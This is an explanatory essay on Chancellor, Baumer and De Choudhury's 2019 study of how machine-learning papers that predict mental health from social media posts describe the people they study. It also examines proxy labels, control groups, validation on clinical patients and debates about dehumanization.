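# "Who Is the 'Human' in Human-Centered Machine Learning": The 2019 Study by Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury

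## The study's subject, authors and method

In *Who Is the “Human” in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2019), Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury asked how computer scientists write about the people whose mental health they try to predict from social media posts. They read 55 papers and found that researchers describe the same people as patients, social media users, scientific subjects, data and persons, usually in four or five of these ways in a single paper. They argued that these shifts risk dehumanizing the people the research should help.

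The 55 papers belong to a line of work that began in 2013. Computer scientists have since built programs to predict depression, schizophrenia, eating disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts from what people post. They hope to get people help earlier, monitor them better and reach those who never see a clinician. Chancellor and colleagues use "mental health status" to cover these disorders and closely related symptoms.

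### How a program learns to predict depression

Researchers begin by collecting accounts and their posts. They then label each account "depressed" or "not depressed", which is the answer the program should learn to give. A clinician's diagnosis is rarely available, so researchers rely on a proxy signal, an observable stand-in. In *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (2020), Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed 75 studies, the original 55 and 20 more, and counted the signals used. In 25 studies, researchers used membership of an online community or a similar network tie. In 17, they searched for people's own statements, such as "I was diagnosed with...", and in 14 they gave consenting participants a screening questionnaire. Only one team used diagnostic codes from medical records.

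The program also needs a control group of accounts whose owners supposedly do not have the condition. Some teams screened the owners or had an expert check their posts. In 23 of the 75 studies, the researchers drew the accounts at random from the platform, so an unknown number of the owners may have the condition.

Next the researchers turn each account into a row of numbers called features. Most features come from language, such as how often certain words occur. Others record behavior, like the number of followers or the share of posts made at night. Some teams used seven features and others more than 15,000. A learning algorithm then searches for the combination of features that best separates the two groups. Researchers test the result on accounts they kept out of the training. The most common method is cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine,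 test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test.

Reported accuracy, which often lies between 80 and 90 percent, measures agreement with the labels. If the label was membership of a depression forum, 85 percent accuracy means that the program correctly sorted 85 of every 100 accounts into forum members and others. It does not measure how many of the members have depression, which matters a great deal when researchers go on to write about "depressed people".

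### Between a dataset and a human subject

Work of this kind falls between two research traditions. Machine learning developed using large public datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of images on which many teams test their methods. Researchers who download it don't interact with the people in the pictures and have few rules about what they owe them. In medicine and psychology, by contrast, researchers study human subjects who give consent, and an ethics board reviews the plan. In the United States, the principles these boards use come from the Belmont Report of 1978, whose values Chancellor and colleagues list as beneficence, justice and autonomy.

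Researchers can collect social media posts in bulk without speaking to anyone, as with the images in ImageNet, but the predictions they make from the posts concern the health of the people who wrote them. One example of how researchers have handled this is a 2016 paper that Chancellor and De Choudhury wrote with three others, on the severity of mental illness in pro-eating-disorder communities on Instagram. In a single sentence, they explained that they had not sought approval from an ethics board because the "data" was public and they had not interacted with their "subjects".

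Chancellor and colleagues place this research under human-centered machine learning, or HCML. In 2019 the name had no agreed definition, and they used it for prediction systems that serve societal goals and focus on human needs. In *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Chancellor (2023) later defined it more strictly as a set of practices for building and criticizing such systems that gives technical innovation and "human and social concerns" equal weight. The name implies that people are at the center of the research, so the 2019 study examines who those people are in the field's papers.

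All three authors had worked on parts of this question before. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor at Georgia Tech, helped found the field as lead author of three of its first eight papers, all from 2013, including one on predicting depression from Twitter. Stevie Chancellor was completing her doctorate in the same school. In her 2019 dissertation, *Human-centered algorithms and ethical practices to understand deviant mental health behaviors*, she applied machine learning to online groups that promote eating disorders as a lifestyle choice, and considered how such research affects those groups. Eric Baumer, of Lehigh University, came from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people and computers work together. He had criticized that field's habit of treating everyone whom a technology affects as its "user", most directly in *Post-Userism*, a 2017 paper with Jed Brubaker.

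In 2019 the three also organized a workshop, "Where is the Human?", with Kori Inkpen of Microsoft and Michael Veale of University College London. The workshop, held at the major HCI conference CHI, was about the gap between HCI and artificial intelligence. One topic they proposed was how to account for people who never use a system but whose data went into it. The study addresses that topic in one field.

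### Building the corpus

Computer scientists publish much of their work in conference proceedings, which the usual scholarly indexes cover badly. Google Scholar returned too many candidates, more than 200,000. Chancellor and colleagues therefore chose 41 conferences and journals by hand, drawing on earlier reviews and their own knowledge of the area. The list included *Science*, the medical journal *JAMA*, and specialist meetings on language processing and computer vision.

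In May 2018 they searched these venues for papers from 2008 to 2017 that paired a mental health term, such as "bipolar disorder", with a social media term, such as "forum". The search gave 4,420 records. Removing duplicates, literature reviews and other items that were not full original studies left 2,344 (the appendix diagram prints 3,389 here, but only 2,344 fits its next subtraction, of 2,257 records to leave 87). Chancellor and De Choudhury repeat the figure of 2,344 in their 2020 review. Titles and abstracts then ruled out everything but 87 papers, which the team read in full against four rules:

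1. The paper had to treat mental health in a clinically specific way: a mood or psychosocial disorder, a recognized symptom or a degree of severity. General happiness or well-being did not count, nor did autism or ADHD.
2. Its method had to be quantitative prediction, for example by regression or machine learning.
3. Its data had to come from social networking sites, blogs or forums. Search-engine logs and most app data fell outside.
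4. The prediction had to concern individuals. Papers that estimated only the state of a group or community were out.

Of the 87 papers, 44 passed. The team then searched the reference lists of those 44, found 519 more candidates and kept 11, for a total of 55 papers.

According to the appendix, 28 of the 55 papers used Twitter and nine used the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury included only English-language venues because they could not assess work in other languages. The corpus therefore includes research on Chinese and Japanese posts, but only research published in English. This limit matters more here than in most reviews because the study is about wording, and the corpus doesn't show how researchers describe people when they write in Chinese or Japanese.

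The fourth rule still allowed papers in which researchers classified single posts and then treated the result as a fact about the writer. Including them was useful because Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury wanted to examine, among other things, this step from post to person.

### Reading the papers

The researchers used thematic discourse analysis. A discourse here is a pattern of wording that shapes how readers understand its subject. For example, "patient" and "sufferer" belong to one discourse because both place a person in relation to an illness, while "sample" and "test set" place the same person in a computation. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that the ways people speak about things help to form those things.

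Chancellor, the lead author, read the whole corpus and marked each term that stood for the people under study. She developed her categories from the reading rather than from a fixed list. Four questions guided her: who the subject of the prediction is, how the paper represents that subject, what words substitute for the human being, and who is supposed to benefit. She coded whole sentences, so one sentence about "depressed users" and a "control group" could receive several codes. During the work, the team decided to leave out literature reviews, because researchers use them to report how other people have described their subjects.

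The coding produced 164 terms. The three authors then met to discuss the patterns and sorted the terms that occurred in more than one paper into five discourses. A few terms, including "group" and "case", did not fit any of the five.

Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury count how many papers contain a term and state no minimum number of uses, so a paper that says "patient" once in its introduction counts the same as one that says it on every page. Some of the mixing of discourses is also nearly inevitable, because it would be hard to write about machine learning on Twitter without using both "data" and "user". The number of discourses in a paper is therefore weak evidence of confusion by itself, and the argument has to depend more on the close readings of particular sentences.

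### One coder, two insiders

Only Chancellor coded the papers, and the authors report no measure of agreement with a second coder. That was normal for their field. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) examined 251 qualitative papers from CHI and CSCW, the conference whose proceedings include the Chancellor study. Only 12.7 percent of the papers reported inter-rater reliability, a measure of how often coders working separately assign the same codes. Among the CSCW papers, the figure was 8.5 percent.

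McDonald and colleagues also explain when the omission matters. They argue that one coder is enough for a task as simple as noting whether a word is present, and that agreement may not matter when codes are only a step toward an interpretation. They see a strong case for the statistic when findings depend on frequency counts, and they recommend several coders when researchers may find what they expect to find. Both conditions apply here to some extent. Anyone can check whether a paper contains the word "patient", but it takes judgment to decide that "score", "lexicon" or "behavior" stands for a person in a given sentence, and to assign the term to one discourse rather than another. The finding that 46 of the 55 papers mix four or five discourses depends on those decisions. The 2019 study describes no second pass, whereas for their 2020 review Chancellor and De Choudhury had the first author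 code every paper twice, in random order, which at least guards against drift in the coding.

In a short note, the authors disclose that two of them have work in the corpus, and they call themselves "critical insiders". They do not say how many papers this involves, but the appendix lists 11 by De Choudhury, alone or with others, which is a fifth of the corpus. Chancellor co-wrote two of the 11, and Baumer has no papers in the corpus.

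People who have built these systems know which wording the mathematics requires and which is only habit, and their colleagues cannot easily dismiss them as hostile outsiders. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury also fault one of their own papers, on recovery from anorexia, for calling a sample a "user population" and for writing about everyone in it as "she". They cite another paper that De Choudhury co-wrote, on schizophrenia, as an example of confusing language because it sets "users with schizophrenia" against "healthy controls".

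The difficulty is that insiders may overlook what an outsider would question. Chancellor and colleagues quote the 2016 Instagram paper's sentence about ethics approval and present it as an example of researchers recognizing the distinction between data and people. A critic from medicine might have started with the missing ethics review. Their first example of a paper with consistent wording, a study of new mothers on Twitter, is also one of De Choudhury's. The choice may well be justified, but readers can't easily check because the appendix lists the papers without their codes. The coder was a doctoral candidate reading the work of a professor in her own school. Baumer, the only author with no papers in the corpus, could have coded a portion independently, but the study mentions him only in the later discussion of themes.

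Disclosing the authors' experience does not fix this problem. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, warn that statements about researchers' positions can become a formality that puts identity ahead of interpretation. They would rather authors trace how they reached their understanding. The 2019 note falls short of that because its authors write that their experience "undoubtedly" affected their perspective but do not name a code or a grouping that it changed.

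## Five ways the papers describe people

Chancellor and colleagues found 164 terms for people. Of these, 91 occurred in two or more papers, and 87 of those 91 belong to the five discourses. The count of 31 for "data" includes only papers that use the word in place of the people who produced the data, though all 55 papers almost certainly mention data somewhere.

| Discourse | Most common terms (number of papers) | Terms in the discourse |
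|---|---|---|
| Disorder/Patient | patient (17), depression (10), depressed (9), sufferer (9) | 24 |
| Social Media | user (55), post (25), tweets (16), content (15) | 23 |
| Scientific | population (29), control (21), participant (16), subject (10) | 9 |
| Data/Machine Learning | data (31), sample (25), dataset (18), class (16) | 13 |
| Person | people/person (47), individual (40), she/he (11), woman (7) | 18 |

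"Group", which fits none of the five, occurs in 35 papers, more than any scientific or data term. The Disorder/Patient discourse has the largest vocabulary, but most of its words are rare. "Patient" occurs in 17 papers, while "normal" and "neurotypicals", which Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury strongly object to, occur in three each. So some of the problems they describe are common across the field, while others are limited to a few teams.

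### Patients and "normal" users

In 2014 Nakamura and three colleagues analyzed 200 people whose blogs were tagged "depression" on a Japanese health portal and called them "long-term patients". A doctor will take that phrase to mean that these people have been diagnosed and are being treated. According to Chancellor and colleagues, none of the 55 teams recruited people through a clinic or formally confirmed that they were in care. The few teams that did check diagnoses or treatment dates had the best grounds for writing "patient", but they did not use the word.

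Other researchers named a group after the disorder. Judy Hanwen Shen and Frank Rudzicz (2017) used participation in r/Anxiety, a Reddit forum, as their proxy signal and wrote about the "Anxiety group". Anxiety can be a passing feeling, a symptom of another illness or a class of disorders, and researchers cannot tell from forum participation which of these a person has.

The papers also had to name their comparison groups. Vedula and Parthasarathy (2017) compared "potentially depressed users" with "normal users". "Potentially" allows for doubt about who is depressed, but "normal" assumes that the other users are well, which few teams in the corpus had checked. Chancellor and colleagues also object to "normal" because it stigmatizes everyone else.

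### From a post to a person

Some social media terms, such as "user" and "poster", refer to a person who acts, and others, such as "account" and "post", refer to what that person leaves on the site. Errors arise when researchers classify posts and then write about the people behind them. Gkotsis and colleagues (2017) wrote about detecting disorders in people and populations, but Chancellor and colleagues point out that their evidence about each person was a single post in a Reddit community on mental illness. Homan and colleagues (2014) looked for distress in the text of tweets to identify when people needed urgent help. None of the 55 teams showed how one distressed post reveals urgent risk or a lasting disorder. A diagnosis of major depression requires symptoms that last at least two weeks, so a program can classify a post correctly and still be wrong about its writer.

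Jamil, Inkpen and colleagues (2017) were more careful in moving from tweets to users. In *Monitoring Tweets for Depression to Detect At-risk Users*, they trained one program to classify tweets and another to classify users. Only 5 percent of the tweets they labeled indicated depression. The tweet program found most of these but also flagged many others by mistake, so they did not classify anyone from its output alone. They used it to estimate the share of each person's tweets that indicated depression, and gave that estimate to the second program as one of its features.

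Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, combined each person's tweets by day and, in a second analysis, by week. They thought a single tweet might be too small a unit, and a whole posting history seemed too large because someone with a diagnosis is not ill all the time. They still wrote "depressed tweets" in places, and admitted this was loose shorthand for a day's tweets by someone in the depressed group.

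Papers can also treat membership of a forum as evidence of a condition. Masuda, Kurahashi and Onari (2013), in *Suicide Ideation of Individuals in Online Social Networks*, studied the Japanese network mixi and counted users as having suicidal thoughts if they belonged to at least one "suicidal community". Each community needed the word "suicide" in its name, at least 1,000 members, recent discussion and open admission. Seven qualified, but the researchers dropped three because of their names, including one that seemed to be about methods. Anyone could join the remaining four, including people who had lost a relative or were worried about a friend. The model therefore predicted membership, although Masuda and colleagues described it as suicidal thinking.

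Researchers kept taking this step after 2019. In *Schizophrenia Detection Using Machine Learning Approach from Social Media Content*, Bae and colleagues (2021) separated posts in a schizophrenia forum from posts in six other Reddit forums with up to 96 percent accuracy. They concluded that "individuals experiencing schizophrenia-related difficulties" use distinctive language. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a 2022 review, notes that the team had no evidence that the forum's users had a clinical diagnosis. The other six forums covered subjects such as fitness, jokes and parenting, so the topic of a post may explain much of the accuracy. Their program still worked on texts without the word "schizophrenia", but even without that word, posts about hallucinations and delusions are easy to tell from posts about exercise.

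### Participants and control groups

Readers of medical research take "participant" to mean someone who agreed to be in a study that an ethics board had reviewed. Some teams in the corpus used it roughly this way. Guan and colleagues (2015) sent invitations on Sina Weibo and recruited more than 900 people for a survey. Other teams used "participant" or "subject" for people whose public posts they had collected without any contact. Yu-chun Shen and colleagues (2013) wrote that their system could find "potential subjects who are suffering depression but are unaware of it".

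The word "control" raises a different problem, which affects the reported accuracy. Medical researchers check that their controls don't have the condition being studied. Most teams in the corpus didn't check, and randomly drawn accounts will include some whose owners have the condition.

In a hypothetical study, researchers find 1,000 people who all have depression and draw 1,000 random accounts as "controls", but 80 of the controls (8 percent) also have depression. A perfect detector flags all 1,080 people with depression, and the researchers count the 80 as errors because they are labeled "not depressed". Precision, the share of flagged people who are labeled as depressed, is then 1,000 / 1,080, or 92.6 percent, although the detector made no mistakes.

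If there are *P* people in the first group and *C* controls, and a share *s* of the controls have the condition, a perfect detector's precision is *P* / (*P* + *sC*), which falls as the control group grows. With 10,000 controls in the same example, 800 would have depression and precision would be 55.6 percent.

Unchecked controls thus make a good detector look worse than it is, so researchers who use them are not inflating their own results. But the wrong program can get the best score. If all 1,000 people in the first group came from one forum, a program that recognized only the forum's members would score 100 percent, higher than the perfect detector.

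This matters more when the condition is common. In a 2015 schizophrenia study from the corpus, Mitchell, Hollingshead and Coppersmith compared 174 Twitter users who reported a diagnosis with 174 randomly chosen users. Schizophrenia affects fewer than one person in a hundred, so they would expect at most one or two cases among the controls. For depression, anxiety or stress, the number would be much larger.

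The way researchers collect a comparison group may also change the result. In *Detecting and Characterizing Eating-Disorder Communities on Social Media*, Wang, Brede and colleagues (2017) compared 3,380 Twitter users whom they took to have eating disorders with 30,684 random users, and then with 37,983 users meant to be young and female. To find the young women, they searched for tweets about popular musicians, kept users with common girls' first names, and sampled those users' contacts in the same way. They expected this group to resemble the eating-disorder group more closely than random users did, but their program distinguished the young women from the eating-disorder group slightly more accurately (98.2 percent, against 97.2 percent for random users). They suspected that starting from the musicians had drawn in unusual communities. The program also distinguished the two comparison groups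 from each other with 79.3 percent accuracy, partly because of age and sex, although neither group was supposed to be ill.

Screening the controls removes only some of the people with depression. Reece and colleagues asked volunteers whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, and called those who had not "healthy". They also cite a survey of one large city in which 45 percent of cases of major depression were undiagnosed. At that rate, their question would remove 44 of the 80 depressed controls in the invented example and leave 36.

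Researchers can at least define "control" for readers. In a 2016 paper on suicide attempts, Coppersmith and colleagues discussed the problem and explained that their controls were random English-speaking users matched by age and gender. But elsewhere in the paper they contrasted people who attempt suicide with "neurotypicals", a claim about mental health that random sampling can't support.

### People as "positive" examples

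"Positive example" accurately describes a row of numbers labeled "depressed", and Chancellor and colleagues accept that researchers need such terms to describe their methods. They object when the terms obscure how a piece of data came to represent a person. For instance, Prieto and colleagues (2014) called a tweet "positive" if its content indicated a disease or state in its writer. That definition turns a judgment about a tweet into a label for a person before training begins.

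Describing people as "classes" can mislead in a different way. In a 2013 paper on depression, De Choudhury and three colleagues reported that engagement fell considerably in "the depression class". This finding is about the group, and some members may have become more active, but the research was meant to make predictions about individuals.

Descriptions can also leave people out. Thin Nguyen and colleagues (2014) described their contribution as mining blogs for data that could be useful in depression studies, without mentioning the bloggers. Guangyao Shen and colleagues (2017) wrote about "harvesting social media data", and Chancellor and colleagues take the verb as a sign that researchers treat people as a resource. This is weak evidence, since programmers routinely use "harvesting" to mean automated collection, and they are collecting posts.

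### "People" and "she"

Words like "people" and "individuals" often imply more than the evidence supports, though they sound more respectful. Yu-chun Shen and colleagues found differences between weekdays and weekends in their data and attributed them to the trouble "depressed people" can have at work, but they had no clinical confirmation that the writers were depressed. "Users whose posts we labeled as depressed" would have been clumsier but closer to what the researchers knew.

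A second example from Chancellor and colleagues is less convincing. Braithwaite and colleagues (2016) built a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree labeled an individual "nonsuicidal" if their rate of achievement-related words exceeded 1.46. Chancellor and colleagues object that the tree classified posts and that its creators applied the result to people. But they also list the same paper among the few whose researchers screened consenting participants, which is better evidence about people than most papers in the corpus have.

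Gendered words cause a more specific error. The 2016 paper on recovery from anorexia uses "she" for everyone, but Chancellor and colleagues later put the share of men among people with eating disorders at about a third, and Wang and colleagues put the share of women at 95 percent. Assuming that people with eating disorders are female also affects research design. Wang and colleagues chose their younger comparison group by girls' names but did not filter the eating-disorder group by sex, so any men in it had no counterparts in that comparison group.

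### Several discourses in one paper

Forty-six papers mix four or five discourses, and the other nine use three. Papers can mix discourses within a single sentence. In *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia* (Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues, 2017), clinicians judged whether 671 Twitter users' statements about having schizophrenia were genuine. Chancellor and colleagues worry that the paper's contrast between "users" and "healthy controls" will lead readers to infer that the researchers sampled the two groups differently.

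More often, the wording changes between sections. The main example is the eating-disorder paper by Wang and colleagues. In the introduction, they "sample individuals" and hope to guide interventions for them, but in the methods and results they mostly call the same people "users", a "sample" or a "dataset".

The change is less clear-cut than this suggests. Chancellor and colleagues quote the introduction with an ellipsis, and the omitted text already contains "ED-ed users" ("ED-ed" means "eating disordered") and "our sampled ED dataset". The data section uses "individuals" again in the phrase "reliable sample individuals with an illness (i.e., positive samples)", which combines at least three discourses.

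Another change in the same paper matters more than the switch between "individuals" and "users", which both refer to the same 3,380 people, because it adds a claim that could be false. Wang and colleagues set out to find people who "self-identify" as having an eating disorder, but later mostly called them "ED-ed users". In practice, they accepted any profile that contained one keyword about eating disorders, such as "anorexia", "binge" or "thinspo" (a tag for pictures meant to inspire weight loss), and one about weight, such as "lbs". Two such keywords don't prove that someone has a disorder. The label may still be good, because inspectors who looked at 1,000 of the accounts judged 95.2 percent of the owners highly likely to have one.

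### The consistent papers

Chancellor and colleagues also looked for papers in which one or two discourses clearly dominate. They found very few and describe three. Jamil and colleagues wrote about "users" who were "at-risk", and Reece and colleagues about "participants" and "individuals". *Predicting Postpartum Changes in Emotion and Behavior via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz, 2013) uses "mothers" even in the analysis and results.

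The label "mother" was itself inferred. De Choudhury and colleagues searched Twitter for phrases typical of birth announcements and used first names to pick out women. For each candidate, five people paid for small online tasks then looked at ten of her posts and voted on whether she was a new mother, which left 376 women. The program predicted which of them would change sharply after the birth, for example by posting much less. De Choudhury and colleagues called these women "extreme-changing mothers", which describes what they measured, and wrote that they did not yet understand how the measures related to postpartum depression.

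Later researchers were less careful. Reece and colleagues wrote that De Choudhury's Twitter research had "successfully identified new mothers suffering from postpartum depression". They also used "depressed" inconsistently, for both days and people, in a sentence that Chancellor and colleagues quote as an example of consistent wording. The sentence gives totals of 74,990 daily observations, "23,541 depressed", from 204 individuals, "105 depressed".

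Chancellor and colleagues noticed that consistent papers gave more attention to the people involved, with more discussion of data collection, ethics approval or the lack of it, privacy and possible harm. The study gives no count, however, and two of its three examples differ widely. Reece and colleagues had approval from two university ethics boards, obtained informed consent, warned volunteers that others might identify them and let them withdraw their data. De Choudhury and colleagues acknowledged in a section on ethics and privacy that people might not want others to predict their mental state. They mentioned neither consent nor an ethics board, and they quoted, word for word, mothers' posts about panic attacks and crying.

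A study's design may explain both its wording and its ethics. Reece and colleagues recruited volunteers, so they needed consent, and "participants" was the right word. The observation is a reason to look for a link between careful wording and careful conduct, but it does not establish one or suggest that better wording would improve conduct. To test the link, researchers would have to count the ethics disclosures in all 55 papers and compare the papers with consistent wording to the rest, separately for teams that recruited volunteers and teams that collected public posts.

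## Does the wording of papers dehumanize people?

Chancellor and colleagues argue that mixed wording can make researchers lose sight of the people behind the data. Their argument has four steps:

1. Papers on predicting mental health draw on several disciplines, and words such as "data", "model" and "sample" mean different things in each.
2. To work across these disciplines, researchers translate a person's experience into terms that fit a database or a statistical model, and the person becomes an abstraction.
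3. Human-centered machine learning promises to treat people as subjects, with needs and a say of their own, but its methods treat them as objects of study.
4. Psychologists associate a distant, abstract view of people with dehumanization, so the field risks dehumanizing the people it wants to help.

Chancellor and colleagues don't believe that anyone intends to dehumanize people. They think the papers' introductions show a real wish to benefit patients, and they see the risk as a by-product of difficult work across disciplines.

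They expect several bad consequences. Other scientists may be unable to reproduce the work, and clinicians may misread it. Researchers may ignore an online community's purpose and its members' expectations about what stays within it. Stigmatizing words may spread to journalists and the public. Researchers who think of people as "samples" may find it easier to publish traceable quotations, release unethically gathered datasets or experiment without consent.

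These are predictions. In the 2019 study, Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury did not measure whether anyone was harmed, interview people whose posts were in the datasets, or test how readers react to the wording.

### Papers as boundary objects

A boundary object is something that several groups use but each understands differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors and professional biologists worked with the same specimens for different purposes. Chancellor and colleagues suggest that the papers in their corpus "likely act" as boundary objects, and read the shifting vocabulary as a sign that researchers are trying to reconcile the meanings of different fields. The 55 papers appeared in 30 conferences and journals, and few reviewers know mental health, social media and machine learning equally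 well.

The corpus contains words from several disciplines, but that is thin evidence that several disciplines read the papers. A computer scientist might write "patients" in an introduction to persuade other computer scientists that the problem matters, or might alternate between "users" and "individuals" to avoid repetition. In their 2020 review of 75 studies, Chancellor and De Choudhury found that researchers very rarely reported sensitivity and specificity, the measures doctors use to judge a diagnostic test. That suggests many were writing mainly for their own field. To find out, someone would have to check who cites the papers and ask clinicians how they interpret them.

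Different meanings aren't necessarily a fault. The collectors and biologists in Berkeley could cooperate without agreeing on what a specimen was for. Different meanings cause problems when a reader acts on the wrong one, for example when a hospital buys a program tested on "patients" who were bloggers.

### Subjects and objects

Following Foucault, Chancellor and colleagues use "subject" to mean someone with agency and power in relation to others. They see a paradox in a field that promises to put this person at the center and then turns them into a data point.

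The two roles are compatible, however. A laboratory treats a blood sample as an object, and the person who gave it can still ask questions, refuse the test or see the result. Reece and colleagues turned people into rows of numbers just as other teams did, but they gave their volunteers a say by getting their consent. Chancellor and colleagues raise a similar concern when they worry that researchers have little relationship with the communities they study. This criticism is stronger than the paradox, but it is more about how researchers collect data than how they write.

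### Haslam's account and its critics

Chancellor and colleagues base the link to dehumanization on the work of psychologist Nick Haslam, who distinguished two forms in *Dehumanization* (2006). In the animalistic form, people deny others what separates humans from animals, such as self-control and refined emotion, and often feel disgust or contempt. In the mechanistic form, they deny others the core of human nature, including warmth, emotion and agency, and see them as something like machines. They typically feel indifference, and this often happens in medicine and technology. This form requires no hostility, so it suits an argument about well-meaning computer scientists.

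But Chancellor and colleagues apply Haslam's account of dehumanization loosely. They quote his phrase "an abstract and deindividuated view of others", which he lists among the things that often accompany mechanistic dehumanization. In his account, the dehumanization itself is the denial of human attributes. A census official who counts households takes an abstract view of the people in them without believing that they lack feelings. Researchers in 36 of the 75 studies in the 2020 review used measures of mood or emotion to make predictions, so they evidently assumed that the writers they studied had emotions.

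Haslam's list also includes a tendency to explain other people's behavior in "nonintentional, causal terms". Chancellor and colleagues say that prediction methods often produce such explanations. Yet Chancellor and De Choudhury found that none of the 75 studies used causal methods to support its claims. If a program finds that depressed users post more at night, for example, that correlation doesn't explain why they do.

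Haslam and his colleagues measured dehumanization by asking people to rate themselves and others. In one set of studies, undergraduates said they had more of the traits of human nature than the average student. Someone could ask researchers similar questions before and after they work with a dataset, or have them rate the same people described in different words. Without such a test, we can't rule out the reverse explanation, that researchers write "sample" because they have never met the people in it.

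Some psychologists doubt the larger theory. Harriet Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, argued that seeing people as less than human does not reliably put them at risk. Parents don't think babies are rational or mature, but they care for them devotedly. People can also suffer because others see human failings in them, as when the public condemns drug addicts as greedy and lacking in self-control. Over suggested that Haslam's list of human traits is incomplete because he asked how humans differ from other species. If he had asked how humans differ from angels, people might have named spite and jealousy, which they readily attribute to outsiders.

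Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) called this a "straw man" in their reply, *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*. They see dehumanization as a matter of degree and do not claim that it always leads to harm. They add that research on harm rarely draws causal conclusions. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020) argued in *Commentary on Over (2020)* that Over's points were good but her challenges were exaggerated.

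Chancellor and colleagues suggest that abstract wording creates distance and that distance makes researchers careless. Their argument depends on a causal link, but even psychologists who defend the concept of dehumanization don't treat the step from distance to harm as established.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, harms-based approach, in which to dehumanize people is to treat them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. On this view, what researchers do matters more than what they think or write. Publishing a distressed person's post word for word could count as dehumanizing, even in a paper that says "people" throughout. This approach would suit the concern about researchers' conduct better than Haslam's account, but it would require evidence of how researchers treated people, which a list of terms does not provide.

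### Weak measurement

The scientific criticism has much better support. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure, and Chancellor and De Choudhury found problems with it throughout the 75 studies they reviewed. In 33 of them, researchers took the labels from their initial proxy signal at face value. The unchecked control groups described earlier are also a problem of construct validity. No team discussed which proxy would be appropriate for the condition it wanted to predict.

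The review also supports the worry that researchers lose clinical detail. Of the 69 studies that sorted people or posts into categories, 63 used only two, such as "depressed" and "not depressed". A program with only those two categories gives the same answer for mild and severe depression. Researchers can use more categories. Burnap and colleagues, for example, worked with a suicide expert to sort tweets about suicide into six kinds, from genuine disclosures to awareness campaigns.

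Researchers moved from a post to the person who wrote it in 25 of the 75 studies, less often than the 2019 study might lead readers to expect. In 47 studies they made predictions for users directly, and in one they did both.

To assess reproducibility, Chancellor and De Choudhury checked whether researchers had reported five basic facts: the amount of data, the number of features, the algorithm, a method of validation and a measure of performance. Only 32 of the 75 studies reported all five. Researchers most often left out the number of features, which only 42 studies reported. Reproducibility is therefore a problem, but much of it has nothing to do with the words used for people. There is one piece of direct evidence about wording in the 2019 study. Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury struggled to work out where the data came from in some papers because the terms kept changing, though they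 don't say how many papers this affected.

### Testing the programs on patients

Six months before the 2019 study, Ernala, Birnbaum, De Choudhury and colleagues published a more direct test of proxy signals. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019) examined whether programs trained on proxies for schizophrenia could recognize people with a clinical diagnosis.

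They trained three programs on Twitter data. The first used data from 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organization, the second from 412 people who had reported a diagnosis, and the third from 153 people whose reports two clinicians had judged genuine. Each program had a control group of similar accounts that did not mention schizophrenia.

Ernala and colleagues then recruited 88 patients with diagnosed schizophrenia and 55 healthy volunteers who had passed a psychiatric screening. All shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a fourth program on most of this group and tested all four on the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers.

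The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Training group | AUC in cross-validation | AUC in the final test | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the organization | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
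| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-report judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The program that scored best in cross-validation did worst on patients. It had learned to rely on terms such as "mental health", "stigma" and "illness", which are common among people who campaign about schizophrenia or seek support online, but which the patients seldom used. It also treated swearing as a sign of health and therefore missed a patient who swore a lot.

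All three proxy-trained programs were less accurate than calling everyone a patient, which would have been right for 20 of the 29 people. The program trained on patients was right for 22.

With only nine healthy people in the test, one changed answer would noticeably alter the results. A bigger problem is that the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99 percent of the posts from patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues compared the language on the two sites and judged it equivalent, with a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers. Yet when they used a related measure to compare the organization's followers with the patients, they treated 0.91 as evidence of a difference. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the change of site.

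The comparison may also favor the program trained on patients. The data came from Facebook for 73 of the 88 patients but only 32 of the 55 healthy volunteers, so a program could gain some accuracy by recognizing Facebook posts. The experiment shows that a program can get good results on proxy labels without getting them on patients, but it can't show how much of the failure is due to the labels.

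Better wording alone would not have made these programs more accurate. If researchers had called the first group "followers of a schizophrenia organization", the program would still have found 2 patients out of 20, but the accurate wording would have warned clinicians not to use the program for diagnosis. Preventing such misuse is the strongest reason to care about how papers describe people, and it doesn't depend on any theory of dehumanization.

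### Words that stigmatize

Some experimental evidence suggests that words for people with mental illness affect attitudes toward them. For *The Power of Language and Labels* (2016), Granello and Gibbs gave a questionnaire on tolerance to 221 college students, 211 other adults, and 269 professional counselors and counseling students. Half of each group read about "the mentally ill" and the other half about people "with mental illness". Those who read "the mentally ill" were less tolerant in all three groups, and the difference was largest among professional counselors. For example, participants were more likely to agree that "the mentally ill" should be "isolated from the community", according to PsyPost's *Why you should never use the term the mentally ill*. The Conversation's *Labeling people as the mentally ill increases stigma* describes the differences as medium to large.

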